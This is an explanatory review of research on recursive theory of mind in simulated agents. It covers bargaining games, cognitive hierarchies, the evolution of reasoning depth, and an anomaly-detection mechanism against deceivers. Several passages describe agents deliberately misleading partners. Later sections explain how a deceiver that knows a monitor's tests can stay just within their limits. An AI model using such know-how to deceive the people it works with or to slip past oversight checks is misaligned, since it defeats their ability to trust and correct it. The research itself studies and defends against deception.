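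A zero-order agent in this game considers only what its partner tends to accept. If partners accepted 220 of its last 250 offers to give two chips for one, it estimates an 88% chance that the next such offer will succeed. During a negotiation, it lowers these estimates when its partner refuses an offer or makes a counteroffer, and it lowers them faster if its learning speed is high. An agent with a learning speed of zero repeats its demand until its partner gives in.

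A first-order agent infers its partner's goal from the partner's offers. It rules out any goal for which the offered trade would leave the partner worse off. The agent also predicts how its own offers will change what the partner expects it to accept, so it may try to get a better counteroffer by making an offer that it expects the partner to refuse.

A second-order agent knows that its partner may be inferring its goal, just as it infers the partner's, so it can choose how much to reveal. On one example board, one possible offer would rule out five of the 12 goals and another only two. If the partner initially considers all 12 goals equally likely, the first offer gives it 0.78 bits of information and the second gives it 0.26.

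### Who gets the larger share

Scores for this game are averages over ten runs of 1,000 negotiations, each on a new board, after 200 practice negotiations. Pairs of zero-order agents usually reached a deal that benefited both. But each agent earned more if it learned slowly, because a slow learner makes fewer concessions. If neither agent learned at all, both kept repeating their opening demands, and the negotiation failed. De Weerd and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, because each agent gains by being stubborn but both lose if both are.

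A first-order agent prevents this breakdown because it looks for a trade that its partner will accept. But a stubborn zero-order partner benefits more from the deal, because it never concedes anything and the first-order agent prefers a small gain to none. A second-order agent did no better against a zero-order partner, which again took the larger share because the deeper agent could not get it to concede.

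First-order agents also suffered from assuming that their partners learned at the same speed as they did. When a first-order agent with a learning speed of 0.4 or less had to make the first offer to a zero-order partner, it left the negotiation without making one. It expected its partner to be as stubborn as itself, so it did not think an acceptable trade would be worth the negotiation needed to find it.

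Second-order agents did much better against first-order agents, typically earning more than their partners regardless of who made the first offer or how fast each agent learned. Their scores were no higher when the two learning speeds matched, so they did not need an accurate model of their partner's beliefs. When two second-order agents negotiated with each other, they divided the gains fairly evenly.

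The results did not support De Weerd and colleagues' expectation that deeper agents would also increase the total gain. The best pairs of zero-order agents, with learning speeds of about 0.2, gained more than 400 points between them in an average of 4.4 turns. No pair of second-order agents matched that total, partly because they negotiated for longer. Second-order agents often open with an offer they expect their partner to refuse, and both sides lose a point for each extra round.

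Second-order agents were, however, better at avoiding the conflict between individual and joint gain. A zero-order agent could raise its own score by becoming more stubborn, even though this reduced the pair's combined score. For two second-order agents, the learning speed that gave each the highest score also produced the highest combined score. De Weerd and colleagues conclude that evolution would push zero-order agents, but not second-order agents, towards failed negotiations. They base this on scores at different learning speeds and did not simulate evolution.

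### Competing for a trade

The later study, *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022), simulated a three-player game in which all players can see each other's goals and chips. Two proposers each make one offer to a responder at the same time, and the responder accepts whichever offer raises its score more, or refuses both. Because the responder does not use theory of mind, reasoning more deeply than a first-order agent helps a proposer only to predict its rival.

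The earlier study with fixed orders, which used a similar game, gives an example. A second-order proposer predicts that its rival will offer the responder enough chips to move five tiles. If the proposer makes an equally good offer, it gains 40 points if accepted, but the responder will choose between the two offers at random, so the expected gain is 20. If it offers enough chips for the responder to reach its goal, the proposer gains only 30 points, but the responder is sure to accept. The proposer therefore makes the more generous offer. Its deeper reasoning helps it win the trade, but the responder gets most of the benefit.

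The 2022 study found the same pattern. It used a smaller scoring scale, with 50 points for reaching the goal, 5 for each spare chip, and a penalty of 10 for each tile by which a player fell short. In the most predictable setting, the agents practised 1,000 times with the same board, chips and goals before the scored game, and the scores were averaged over 5,000 runs. Against a zero-order rival, a zero-order proposer gained 14.8 points and a first-order proposer gained 16.8. Higher-order proposers did no better than first-order ones against that rival.

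With two zero-order proposers, each proposer gained about 15 points and the responder 21.4. With two second-order proposers, each proposer gained 14.4 and the responder 28.1. The total rose from about 51 points to 57, but all of the increase went to the responder, and the proposers did slightly worse. Second-order proposers improved their offers only to compete, when they thought the rival might also be considering the responder's wishes.

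Third-order proposers gained more than second-order ones when their rivals also used theory of mind, but they did not increase the responder's gain beyond what second-order proposers had achieved. Fourth-order reasoning added no significant benefit. The study with fixed orders had found no consistent benefit beyond the second order, so the value of third-order reasoning seems to depend on details of the game and the agents.

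### Familiar and unfamiliar boards

The 2022 study's main question was whether theory of mind helps more when the surroundings are less predictable. In a second setting, the board and chips stayed the same but every player received a new goal in each game. Zero-order proposers learned separately for each of the responder's 12 possible goals, so they had only about 83 practice games for each goal. They gained much less than in the first setting, and first-order proposers had a much larger advantage over them.

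In the third setting, the board, chips and goals were all new in every game. There are about 3 × 10^17 possible boards, so a zero-order proposer almost never saw the same one twice. It started out believing that the responder would accept anything, and on a new board it had no experience to correct this, so it asked for all the responder's chips and gained nothing. A first-order proposer competing with it gained 22.0 points on average, because it could work out what the responder wanted on a board it had never seen.

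This result probably exaggerates the value of first-order theory of mind. The zero-order agents of 2015 also faced a new board in every negotiation, but they grouped offers by the number of chips that changed hands, so they could apply what they had learned to new boards. The zero-order agents of 2022 had no such rule, so the difference between 22.0 and 0 shows the advantage of understanding goals over having no way to generalise. A zero-order agent that counted chips would probably have gained something.

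First-order agents had no clear advantage over zero-order ones in 2015, which De Weerd and colleagues attribute at least partly to predictability. When two agents exchange several offers on the same board, a zero-order agent has more chances to learn what its partner will accept. Predictability may also explain why depth tends to help more in competition than in cooperation, since competitors have a reason to be unpredictable. Cooperating partners have a reason to be predictable, so a zero-order agent can learn their behaviour without modelling their minds.

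### How much of this is deception

The 2013 contests involve no deception in the sense used here. Each agent chooses the throw with the highest expected score given its current beliefs about the opponent, without considering how that throw will affect the opponent's later beliefs. In Limited Bidding, it plans for the remaining rounds but assumes that its beliefs about the opponent will stay the same. Such an agent would never throw rock four times to make its opponent expect a fifth. Its opponent may still form false expectations, but the agent does not choose its throws to produce them, and it wins because it predicts better.

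The same is true of the 2022 negotiations. The goals are public, the proposers make their offers at the same time, and neither proposer plans beyond the current game. A deeper proposer wins trades by predicting its rival's offer and offering the responder better terms.

Only the bargaining game with hidden goals gives agents both a reason and a way to mislead. *Higher-order theory of mind in negotiations under incomplete information*, a conference paper by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij on an earlier version of this game, describes how a second-order agent could mislead its partner. The agent has three grey chips and a black one, and its partner has three white chips and a grey one. The partner offers its grey chip for the black chip, which suggests that it needs black. The agent doesn't need the black chip, because it can reach its own goal with two white chips and a grey one.

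The agent could be open about this by asking for two white chips and giving up the black one. The partner then learns that the black chip is available, which helps them find a trade that suits both. Or the agent could propose a trade in which it keeps the black chip. The partner may then conclude that the agent needs black too, and offer more chips for it. This feint is similar to the house buyer's pretended lack of interest, except that the agent exaggerates its interest in something it already owns.

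Unlike the house buyer, an agent that makes an offer in Colored Trails only to create a false impression may be stuck with the trade, because every offer is binding once the partner accepts it. The agent must also choose an offer that an agent with a different goal could plausibly make, because a first-order partner rules out any goal for which the offer would be a bad deal.

A second-order agent signals its goal honestly or misleads its partner, depending on which it expects will score higher. Either could explain why it outscores a first-order partner. De Weerd and colleagues report the scores but not how often agents signaled honestly or misled. Researchers could measure this in the simulation, because a first-order partner assigns a probability to each of the 12 possible goals and revises these probabilities after every offer. If the second-order agent's offers usually raise the probability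 of its true goal, it is mostly informing its partner. If they usually lower that probability, and the partner then concedes more, the agent gets its larger share by deception.

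## Why further recursion stops paying

In the Groningen simulations by de Weerd and colleagues, the gains from theory of mind shrank sharply beyond the second order, partly because the third-order agents in these contests faced opponents that kept switching strategy. Other reasons apply to agents built quite differently.

An extra level of nesting helps an agent only if it leads to a better action. It can lower the agent's expected payoff only if the agent is wrong about how common each type of opponent is or how each type behaves, if the extra reasoning uses up resources, or if opponents can see and react to the agent's depth. Otherwise, taking more types into account cannot lower the expected payoff, because the agent can still choose the action it would have chosen anyway. Often it does choose that action, and then the extra level makes no difference to its payoff.

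### Deep opponents are rare

In the cognitive hierarchy with an average of 1.5 steps of thinking, 81% of players are at levels 0 to 2, and fewer than 7% are above level 3. A level-4 player's only advantage over a level-3 player is that it allows for opponents at level 3, and there are few of those. The table shows what players at each level believe about their opponents and what they guess in a large beauty contest, where the winning number would be about 22.3.

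| Player | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 100% | | | | | 33.3 |
| Level 2 | 40% | 60% | | | | 26.7 |
| Level 3 | 28% | 41% | 31% | | | 23.9 |
| Level 4 | 24% | 36% | 27% | 13% | | 22.8 |
| Level 5 | 23% | 34% | 26% | 13% | 5% | 22.5 |

The beliefs of a level-(k+1) player differ from those of a level-k player by the probability it gives to level k:

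f(k) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k)]

In the cognitive hierarchy model, players assume that everyone else reasons at a lower level than they do, so moving up one level adds one more type of opponent to those they consider. If levels follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5, the added type makes up 60% of the opponents considered after the step from level 1 to level 2, 31% after the next step, then 13%, then 5%. Camerer and colleagues point out that very deep players therefore have nearly the same beliefs, choices and expected payoffs as players one level deeper, so they would gain almost nothing by thinking harder.

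As levels rise, players often settle on the same choice long before their beliefs converge. In rock-paper-scissors with a level 0 that always throws rock, levels 1 and 2 throw paper and every level from 3 upwards throws scissors. Scissors scores 0.36 on average against the whole population and paper only 0.03, so a player gains by moving from level 2 to level 3 but not by going higher. In other games, the 13% probability that a level-4 player assigns to facing a level-3 opponent may be enough to change its choice. By its own estimate, though, it gains at most 13% of what the change would gain against an opponent known to be at level 3.

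This convergence depends on how rare deep players are. If the average number of steps were 4, a level-4 player would believe that 45% of the others were level 3, and its choices would differ from a level-3 player's much more often. Convergence also depends on players having accurate beliefs about the proportions of shallower types. In the level-k model, each player thinks everyone else is exactly one level shallower, so deeper players' beliefs get further from the truth. If a population with the original shares played the beauty contest by level-k rules, the winning number would be about 20. Level 2 would guess 22, level 3 would guess 15 and level 4 would guess 10, so each step after level 2 would move the guess further from the winning number.

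In both models, players also ignore opponents who reason at least as deeply as they do. For a level-3 player, these opponents make up 19% of the population. *Inclusive Cognitive Hierarchy* (Koriyama and Ozkes, 2020) lets players consider opponents at their own level, and shows that in some games this determines how players behave as their depth increases.

In some games, reasoning more deeply doesn't help even if deep opponents are common. Once a player at some level of the cognitive hierarchy chooses an action from an equilibrium in which no one randomises, every deeper player chooses it too. In a two-player beauty contest, for example, the lower number always wins, so a level-1 player chooses zero and deeper players can't do better.

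### Mistaking a simple opponent for a deep one

Deeper reasoning can also lead an agent to the wrong action. Alon and colleagues describe someone who waves to a friend in the street and gets no wave back. The simplest explanation is that the friend did not see the wave. A deeper one is that the friend saw it and chose to ignore it. A still deeper one is that the friend came to that street to upset the person by pretending not to notice. If the friend was just looking the other way, the deeper explanations are over-attribution, which means treating a simple agent's behaviour as the strategy of a sophisticated one.

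Their 2024 simulation of the twelve-round ultimatum game shows that over-attribution can make a DoM(2) receiver slower to recognise a truly random sender. This receiver expects a DoM(1) sender that may pose as random, but it also allows for a sender that really is random. It took about five rounds on average to recognise a truly random sender, while a DoM(0) receiver took about two.

An agent that takes disguises seriously needs longer to learn the truth. In an invented example, a random sender is ten times as likely to make each offer as a simple sender with a minimum, but only twice as likely as a sender that imitates randomness. Starting from even odds, a receiver needs two offers to become at least 95% sure that the sender is random if the alternative is the simple sender, and five if the alternative is the imitator. The delay is reasonable if disguises are common enough.

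The same receiver made a worse mistake with the simple senders that insist on keeping a minimum share. These senders open by offering nothing, which a DoM(1) sender posing as random would not do, so the DoM(2) receiver concluded that they were random. It then accepted most of their low offers, which is the right response to a random sender. But these senders improve their offers only after a rejection, so they kept offering little, and the receiver never saw evidence that it could have influenced them.

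A DoM(0) receiver with no minimum of its own did much better against the same opponents. It kept rejecting offers from the sender with a minimum of 0.5 until the offers reached half the money. The DoM(2) receiver ended up with the same false belief that a DoM(1) sender deliberately causes in a DoM(0) receiver, but here the sender wasn't trying to cause it. The simple sender had no model of the receiver and made low offers to keep more of the money.

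Over-attribution this severe comes from a strict hierarchy, not from depth alone. Apart from the random sender, each agent expects an opponent exactly one level below it. The DoM(2) receiver has a model of these simple senders, because it expects a DoM(1) sender to be thinking about a DoM(0) receiver that is thinking about them, but it does not consider that it might be facing one itself. If it did, it would treat an opening offer of nothing as strong evidence of a simple sender, as the DoM(0) receiver does, and it could test this by rejecting a few worthless offers, losing almost nothing.

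The mistake also changes when behaviour is noisy. At a temperature of 1, the DoM(2) receiver still misidentified a random sender, but took it for a DoM(1) sender with the lower minimum whose choices happened to be erratic. The offers seemed too generous for a sender with the higher minimum. The receiver was wrong about the sender's depth but did not think it was being tricked. Alon and colleagues conclude that ambiguous behaviour makes the receiver suspect a trick only if it also thinks the behaviour is intentional.

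The researchers ran each pairing 20 times. An earlier pilot, *Between prudence and paranoia*, gave similar results with a shorter game and noisier agents. The researchers suggest that paranoia may come from applying too much strategic thinking to innocent behaviour, and not from a lack of theory of mind. This is a hypothesis about people, and the simulation shows only that such a mechanism is possible.

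### The work of nesting

Deeper nesting also takes more computation. In an I-POMDP, the number of decision problems grows exponentially with depth. With three candidate models at each level, an agent faces 3 problems at one level of nesting, 9 at two, 27 at three and 81 at four. But in the cognitive hierarchy with an average of 1.5 steps, the change in beliefs from adding a level falls by more than half after the third.

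The amount of computation does not have to grow this fast. Camerer and colleagues note that a level-k player does all the calculations of the shallower players and then combines the results. Because everyone at a given level behaves alike, each level adds one new calculation. An agent can also reuse calculations in Alon and colleagues' bargaining game, where both players know each other's starting beliefs and see every move. If the three models at each level share the same beliefs about the level below, the agent can solve each problem once and reuse the answer, so four levels require 12 solutions instead of 81.

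Each level of recursion adds some work for every agent, but the work grows exponentially only when the nested models have little in common. This is more likely when players hold private information, because an agent must then consider many beliefs its opponent might have and, for each one, many beliefs the opponent might attribute to the agent.

### Which depths survive selection

If deep reasoning has these drawbacks, natural selection might favour a limited depth. Economists and biologists study this with evolutionary models, in which types with above-average payoffs become more common. In the usual version, the replicator dynamics, the growth rate of a type's share of the population equals its payoff minus the average payoff.

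In *Evolution of Smart-n Players*, Stahl (1991) mixed "dumb" players, who always take the same action, with smart players of different levels. A smart player knows how common each less smart type is and can predict its choices. If a game has only one action that survives repeated elimination of bad choices, the dumb players who happen to take that action do as well as the smartest players, and every level of smartness survives. Stahl concluded that "being right is just as good as being smart". If smartness also carries a penalty that keeps rising with each level, only levels up to some limit survive.

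The result relies on everyone playing the same game forever, so selection can find the right action without anyone working it out. Mohlin (2009), in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, instead studied players who face unfamiliar games and follow the cognitive hierarchy. He found that the depths of reasoning that survive depend on the game, even with no penalty for thinking.

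In a game like the stag hunt, all types above level 0 choose the same action and earn the same payoff, so selection removes only level 0. In hawk-dove, where it is best to fight an opponent who will yield and yield to one who will fight, different depths coexist. If everyone reasoned equally deeply, they would all do the same thing, and anyone who did the opposite would gain. In one game with a single equilibrium, even a population with 79% random players is stable. The other players choose the best response to random play, which earns them nothing when they meet each other.

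Deeper types displace shallower ones in what Mohlin calls Machiavellian games, where the best response to any trick is a slightly more devious trick. His example is Emil Menzel's study of two chimpanzees, Belle and Rock. Belle, the subordinate, knew where food was hidden, and Rock took it whenever she uncovered it. She began to sit on the food, but Rock learned to push her aside and search there. She then waited at a distance until he looked away, and he responded by looking away until she moved. When the experimenters hid an extra piece about ten feet from the main pile, she led him to it and raced to the pile while he took the extra piece.

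In such games, selection eliminates every type that reasons too few rounds to reach the equilibrium. All types that reason deeply enough to reach it survive, so even here selection doesn't favour unlimited depth.

The advantage can disappear if deeper players can see how deep their opponents are. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number, here from 2 to 200. If the numbers match, both players earn that amount. Otherwise, the player with the lower number earns that number plus 2, and the other earns the lower number minus 2. A level-1 player, who expects random play, names 196. A level-2 player who recognises a level-1 opponent names 195 and earns 197, while the level-1 player earns 193. But Mohlin assumes that two level-2 players recognise each other and play the equilibrium, in which both name 2 and earn 2.

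A level-1 player therefore earns far more against a level-2 player than another level-2 player would. The level-2 player outguesses the level-1 player, but the level-1 player benefits because its opponent knows it will not try to undercut. In a smaller version of the game with three levels, the population settled at 24% level 1, 13% level 2 and 64% level 3. The published version, *Evolution of theories of mind* (Mohlin, 2012), uses the level-k model and likewise finds that shallow and deep types coexist under plausible conditions.

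These players do not learn about their opponents during a game. In *Theory of Mind*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) simulated agents that do. Their 0-ToM agent tracks how often its opponent chooses each action, like a zero-order agent on the Groningen scale. A 1-ToM agent models its opponent as a 0-ToM agent that learns in this way, and each deeper agent infers from its opponent's moves which of the shallower types it faces. The researchers simulated every pairing of the five types from 0-ToM to 4-ToM 500 times, and used the payoffs after 512 rounds to calculate which types would spread.

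The study used two games. In hide and seek, which is zero-sum, one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match. In the battle of the sexes, both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which, like a couple who want to spend an evening together but prefer different places.

Deeper agents always beat shallower ones at hide and seek, but they won by less when the difference in depth was larger. Devaine and colleagues call this an informational cost of sophistication. A 4-ToM agent has to work out from the same moves which of four types its opponent is, how that opponent learns, and how random its choices are. These extra possibilities made its predictions less accurate, but still good enough to win. So when hide and seek was the only game, the deepest type took over the population, and the shallower types died out in order of depth.

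The outcome was different in the battle of the sexes. Pairs of 0-ToM agents and pairs of 1-ToM agents failed to coordinate, but agents of different depths did well together. 1-ToM agents with deeper partners did best, and being deeper than 2-ToM brought no advantage. Two 2-ToM agents also coordinated, because one came to believe that its partner was 0-ToM and the other that its partner was 1-ToM, so they behaved like agents of different depths. Selection led to a mixture of 1-ToM and 2-ToM agents.

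When agents played both games, the same mixture took over once cooperation was common enough, and less cooperation was needed when games were longer. Cooperation was the main limit on depth, since the informational demands alone did not stop the deepest agents from winning. Adding players who always followed a Nash equilibrium, or who repeated actions that had earned them rewards, made little difference except in very short games.

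In *Evolution of a theory of mind*, Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024) found a limit to recursion in the centipede game, which is non-cooperative, without imposing a penalty for reasoning. Two players take turns to either take most of a pot or let it double. In the four-step version, the pot starts at 0.5 and the player who takes it gets 80%.

| How the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
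|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes at step 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Player 2 takes at step 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Player 1 takes at step 3 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Player 2 takes at step 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Nobody takes | 6.4 | 1.6 |

Player 2 should take at step 4, because 3.2 is more than 1.6. Player 1 should therefore take at step 3, player 2 at step 2, and player 1 at step 1, which leaves both with very little.

Each strategy in the simulation consisted of a starting belief about when others would take the pot and zero to four rounds of reasoning. In each round, a player considered taking the pot one step before its opponent, but its answer was sometimes one step too early or too late. Successful strategies spread through a population of 500. With the error rate and strength of selection that best matched human behaviour, two rounds of reasoning were the most common and four were the least common. Many surviving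 players began with an optimistic belief that others would wait a long time, and then took the pot somewhat earlier than that.

The payoffs help explain why more reasoning did not help. If player 1 expects player 2 to take the pot at step 2, player 1 takes it at step 1 and gets 0.4. But if player 2 would have waited until step 4, player 1 could have got 1.6 by taking at step 3. Player 1 therefore loses 1.2 by overestimating player 2's depth in this way, but only 0.2 by underestimating it and waiting when player 2 takes at step 2.

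This limit depends heavily on how the players reason and which game they play. When Lenaerts and colleagues tried two other reasoning rules, the populations that best matched human behaviour were those in which zero or one round of reasoning was most common. When the pot stayed the same size, players who did not reason dominated. More frequent errors also favoured shallower reasoning. The two studies also found different limits. Two rounds of reasoning in the centipede game correspond to level 2 in the level-k model, and so to first-order theory of mind on the Groningen scale, while Devaine and colleagues' mixture contains both first- and second-order agents.

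### When more depth still pays

In Stahl's model, selection led to the right action because the game never changed. Robalino and Robson (2014), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, reached the opposite conclusion with games that keep changing. Their players take turns to move, and each combination of moves leads to an outcome drawn from a growing pool. Naive players have to learn each new game separately. Sophisticated players learn others' preferences from the outcomes they choose, and use those preferences to predict their choices in new games.

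When two players each choose between two actions, a game has four possible endings, so a pool of 20 outcomes produces 160,000 games but only 190 pairs of outcomes that a player might have to choose between. Adding one more outcome creates more than 34,000 new games but only 20 new pairs. If new outcomes arrive neither too quickly nor too slowly, the sophisticated players who make the best use of knowledge about these choices take over the population, even if sophistication carries a small disadvantage.

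Robalino and Robson illustrate the difference with vervet monkeys. When a group is losing a fight, a member sometimes gives the leopard alarm call, and all the monkeys scatter. The caller may have made the call once by accident and repeated it because it worked, or it may understand that the others want to avoid leopards. Both callers can mislead their rivals in a fight, but only the second could work out in advance how to do it in a new situation.

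*Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind* (2020) reports a similar result from simulated tournaments. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, did very badly when the game kept changing, and agents with theory of mind had a clear advantage. But these studies compare agents that model other minds with agents that do not. They show why a first model of another agent's preferences is useful, but do not test whether a third or fourth level of nesting is also useful.

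A deeper model is most useful when an agent knows its opponent is deep. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, all players from level 3 upwards throw scissors, so someone who knows the opponent is at level 3 can throw rock and win every time. Against a random member of the population, rock would score −0.39 on average, because most players throw paper. Even against a known opponent, there may be little to gain if the opponent already allows for the obvious trick, as the seller facing the cornered ToM(3) buyer did.

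An agent can get more out of depth if it adjusts its depth to each opponent. Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, propose a rule for doing so. An agent stops nesting when it reaches either its own limit or its estimate of the other agent's sophistication, whichever is lower. It also stops earlier if the next level is not worth the effort, which happens when:

ΔC(k) < κ

Here ΔC(k) is how much more confident the agent expects to become by reasoning at depth k instead of k−1, and κ is the effort the extra level takes. The rule avoids unnecessary levels of reasoning if the agent correctly estimates the other's sophistication, but Gurney and Marsella have not tested it on people or in competition.

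The rule also measures the benefit of depth by the agent's confidence, even though a confident agent can be wrong. The DoM(2) receiver has a coherent explanation for the low offers it keeps accepting, so it would see no reason to look for another. Devaine and colleagues' agents and the Groningen agents are better protected against this mistake because they keep considering shallower models of the opponent and give those models more weight when they predict the opponent's moves.

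## How a shallower agent can protect itself

A shallow agent cannot work out why a deeper opponent acts as it does, but it can check whether any opponent it knows about would act that way. Alon and colleagues turn this check into an algorithm in their 2026 paper. They borrow the idea from computer security, where a monitoring program may catch an intruder with a stolen password because the intruder uses the account differently from its owner. They also give the example of a parasite that enters an ant colony disguised as an ant and then eats instead of working, which the ants can notice without understanding the disguise.

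Alon and colleagues' ℵ-mechanism (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph) checks after each round whether the opponent fits any type on the agent's list. If none fits, the agent stops acting on its beliefs about the opponent and switches to a fallback policy. Alon and colleagues assume that the only types missing from the list are those of other depths, so a mismatch always means that the agent has misjudged how deep its opponent is.

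### Two tests for every type

The first test checks whether the opponent's behaviour is typical of the type. Some types choose each action with a fixed probability, whatever has happened so far. For these, the agent compares how often it has seen each action with how often it should have:

|observed share − expected share| ≤ δ × expected share

For example, if a type plays left 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the opponent must play left in 72% to 88% of its moves. Observed shares vary widely in the first few rounds, so δ changes with the length of the game.

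This comparison doesn't work for a type that reacts to events, such as a sender who raises the offer after a rejection. For such a type, the agent simulates it 200 times and compresses each simulated sequence of actions with gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive sequences shrink the most. The opponent's real sequence passes if its compression ratio lies between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the simulated ones. With δ at 0.1, the real sequence fails if it is more or less repetitive than about 90% of the simulated ones.

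Compression detects the deceptive sender's repeated offers, which did not count as evidence against the random type in the receiver's Bayesian update. A random sender is very unlikely to be that repetitive. With 11 possible offers, it would make the same offer at least 11 times out of 12 in only about one in 2.4 billion games.

The second test checks the agent's reward. The agent again runs 200 simulations, this time of how much it would have earned by now against each type, and checks that its actual total lies between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles of the simulated totals. Alon and colleagues added this test because a deceiver in a competitive game profits at the victim's expense, so the victim should eventually earn less than it expected.

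A type has to pass both tests in every round. If it fails once, the agent rules it out for the rest of the game, because the agent assumes that opponents cannot change type. Higher values of δ and ω make the compression and reward tests stricter, although the paper sometimes describes a small ω as strict.

### The fallback

The fallback is meant to take away whatever the deceiver hoped to gain. In a zero-sum game, the agent plays minimax. In a repeated mixed-motive game, it uses a grim trigger, retaliating permanently. A receiver in the ultimatum game rejects every remaining offer, so neither player earns anything more.

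Rejecting an offer of 0.1 hurts the receiver too, so the policy makes sense only as a threat. Alon and colleagues assume that the deceiver knows exactly how the mechanism works. The threat relies on the DoM(1) sender's ability to simulate the receiver, which also lets it deceive. The simulation includes the receiver's tests, so the sender foresees the retaliation before provoking it.

### One game with the mechanism on

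If the receiver lacks the mechanism, a DoM(1) sender can pose as a random sender by offering 0.4 once and 0.1 eleven times. Suppose it tries this against a receiver that has the mechanism, with ω at 0.1, and the receiver accepts every offer until the mechanism is triggered.

The opening offer rules out the two simple senders that insist on a minimum. Those senders open by offering almost nothing, so the receiver should have earned less than 0.4 from them, and the reward test also rejects a type when the reward is too high. Only the random type remains, so this table compares the receiver's total with the lowest total a random sender would plausibly have given.

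| Round | Offer | Receiver's total | Lowest total that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

After the third round, no type fits the sender's behavior, and the receiver rejects the remaining nine offers. The sender ends up with 2.4 instead of 10.5, and the receiver with 0.6 instead of 1.5. The mechanism leaves both players worse off if the sender doesn't foresee the retaliation.

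A sender that does foresee it must give away at least 4.6 units in total to pass the reward test in all twelve rounds, about three times as much as before. It must also vary its offers to pass the compression test.

The simulated senders adapted in roughly this way. With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, both deceptive senders still posed as random, but their offers varied more. The ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. Both senders eventually offered too little, which set off the fallback. When δ was raised to 0.3, the sender with a minimum of 0.1 set off the fallback after six rounds, and the ratio was still lower than without the mechanism.

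A lower ratio doesn't mean the receiver earns more, because retaliation reduces both players' earnings. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) call the outcome "more equitable (if potentially less lucrative)" in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, an earlier version of the paper.

### Who gains at which settings

To see how much the results depend on the settings, Alon and colleagues ran each combination of five δ values and five ω values 50 times (a figure caption gives 20). A deceived receiver without the mechanism earns about 0.1 per round.

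Against the sender with a minimum of 0.1, most combinations of the two parameters increased the receiver's reward, and low values of both roughly doubled it. Other combinations cut the reward by more than half.

The sender with a minimum of 0.5 stopped taking part at most settings. A random sender gives away half the money on average, so a sender that insists on keeping half has almost nothing to gain from imitating one faithfully. The threat deterred this sender, but the receiver lost a partner and earned more than 0.1 per round only when δ and ω were both 0.1.

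### False alarms and faithful imitations

The mechanism does the most harm when the sender actually is random. Against such a sender, a receiver without the mechanism gets about 0.5 per round. The loosest settings reduced this to about 0.4, and the strictest reduced it to almost nothing. The probability of at least one false alarm during the game was below one half when both parameters were 0.1, and close to one when they were high.

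These rates follow from the design. If the receiver accepts every offer, the reward test rejects a truly random sender nearly a fifth of the time in any round even at ω = 0.1, and more than half the time at ω = 0.3. The receiver repeats the test up to twelve times, runs a second test each time, and never reconsiders a type that has failed.

At the loosest settings, the receiver loses about 0.1 per round against a random sender and gains about 0.1 against the deceiver with the lower minimum. If it meets no other partners, the mechanism raises its income only if deceivers are more common than random senders.

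Other harmless partners can also set off the retaliation. They might be unusually generous, make an odd choice by accident, or be too shallow. The agent tests only for opponents exactly one level below itself, so a DoM(2) agent can treat a simple opponent as an anomaly. Alon and colleagues suggest testing for all shallower types and replacing pass or fail with a measure of how well each type fits. They also suggest that an oversensitive mechanism like this could produce paranoia in people without any over-attribution. The person would sense that something was wrong without having an elaborate theory about it.

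A sender that knows the tests can deceive the receiver while staying just within their limits. Alon and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The receiver still believes the sender is random, and the mechanism leads the sender to deceive more carefully. But the sender has to treat the receiver almost as well as a random sender would, which limits how much the sender gains from the false belief.

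A sender that perfectly imitates a random sender can leave the receiver with less than it would earn if it knew the truth. For example, a sender with a minimum of 0.1 can afford to give away most of the money, and a receiver who recognised such a sender could bargain for more than half. Neither test reveals this loss, because the receiver still earns what it expects.

### Safe play in the zero-sum game

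In the game with two hidden payoff tables, the defended agent is a DoM(1) row player that bluffs, and a DoM(2) column player exploits the bluff. With the mechanism, the row player notices that a DoM(0) column player would hardly ever choose the right-hand column. It has to rely on the frequency test because payoffs stay hidden until the end. It then switches to minimax, which in table 1 means playing the safe top row. The column player responds by choosing the middle column and both players earn nothing, so the row player's best defence is to play honestly.

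The row player loses nothing by making this switch when its bluff is already failing. After a false alarm, it would lose 4 per round by switching, because bluffing a real DoM(0) column player earns 4 per round and honest play earns nothing.

Minimax protects the row player completely because the row player knows the table and has a safe row. A DoM(0) column player, the original victim of the bluff, has no such option, because no mixture of columns can guarantee an average loss of less than 2 in a single round against a row player who knows the table. The appendix that describes this game reports no results for a defended column player.

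### Simpler protections

Random play protects a player of rock-paper-scissors but not a receiver in the ultimatum game, because if the chance of acceptance doesn't depend on the offer, the sender does best to offer nothing.

An agent can also ignore signals that are easy to fake. The suspicious sellers simulated by Alon and colleagues in 2023 work out which signals to ignore by modelling a deceptive buyer, but a shallow seller could follow the same policy as a fixed rule. A house seller who ignores whether buyers ask for a second viewing cannot be misled by a keen buyer who doesn't ask. But the seller also learns nothing from honest buyers who do ask, and so gives up the higher prices that their requests would have justified.

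Refusing bad deals works better, at least in theory. Suppose a receiver in the ultimatum game rejects every offer below 0.4, whoever makes it, and the deceptive senders know this. Their best offer is then 0.4, because the 0.6 they keep is above both their minimums. A random sender won't adapt, but the receiver loses only the offers below 0.4. The table compares the receiver's average earnings per round. The last column is calculated, and the others come from the simulations.

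| Sender | No defence | ℵ-mechanism at low settings | Rejecting offers below 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly random | About 0.5 | About 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Deceiver with a minimum of 0.1 | About 0.1 | About 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Deceiver with a minimum of 0.5 | About 0.1 | Slightly more than 0.1 | 0.4 |

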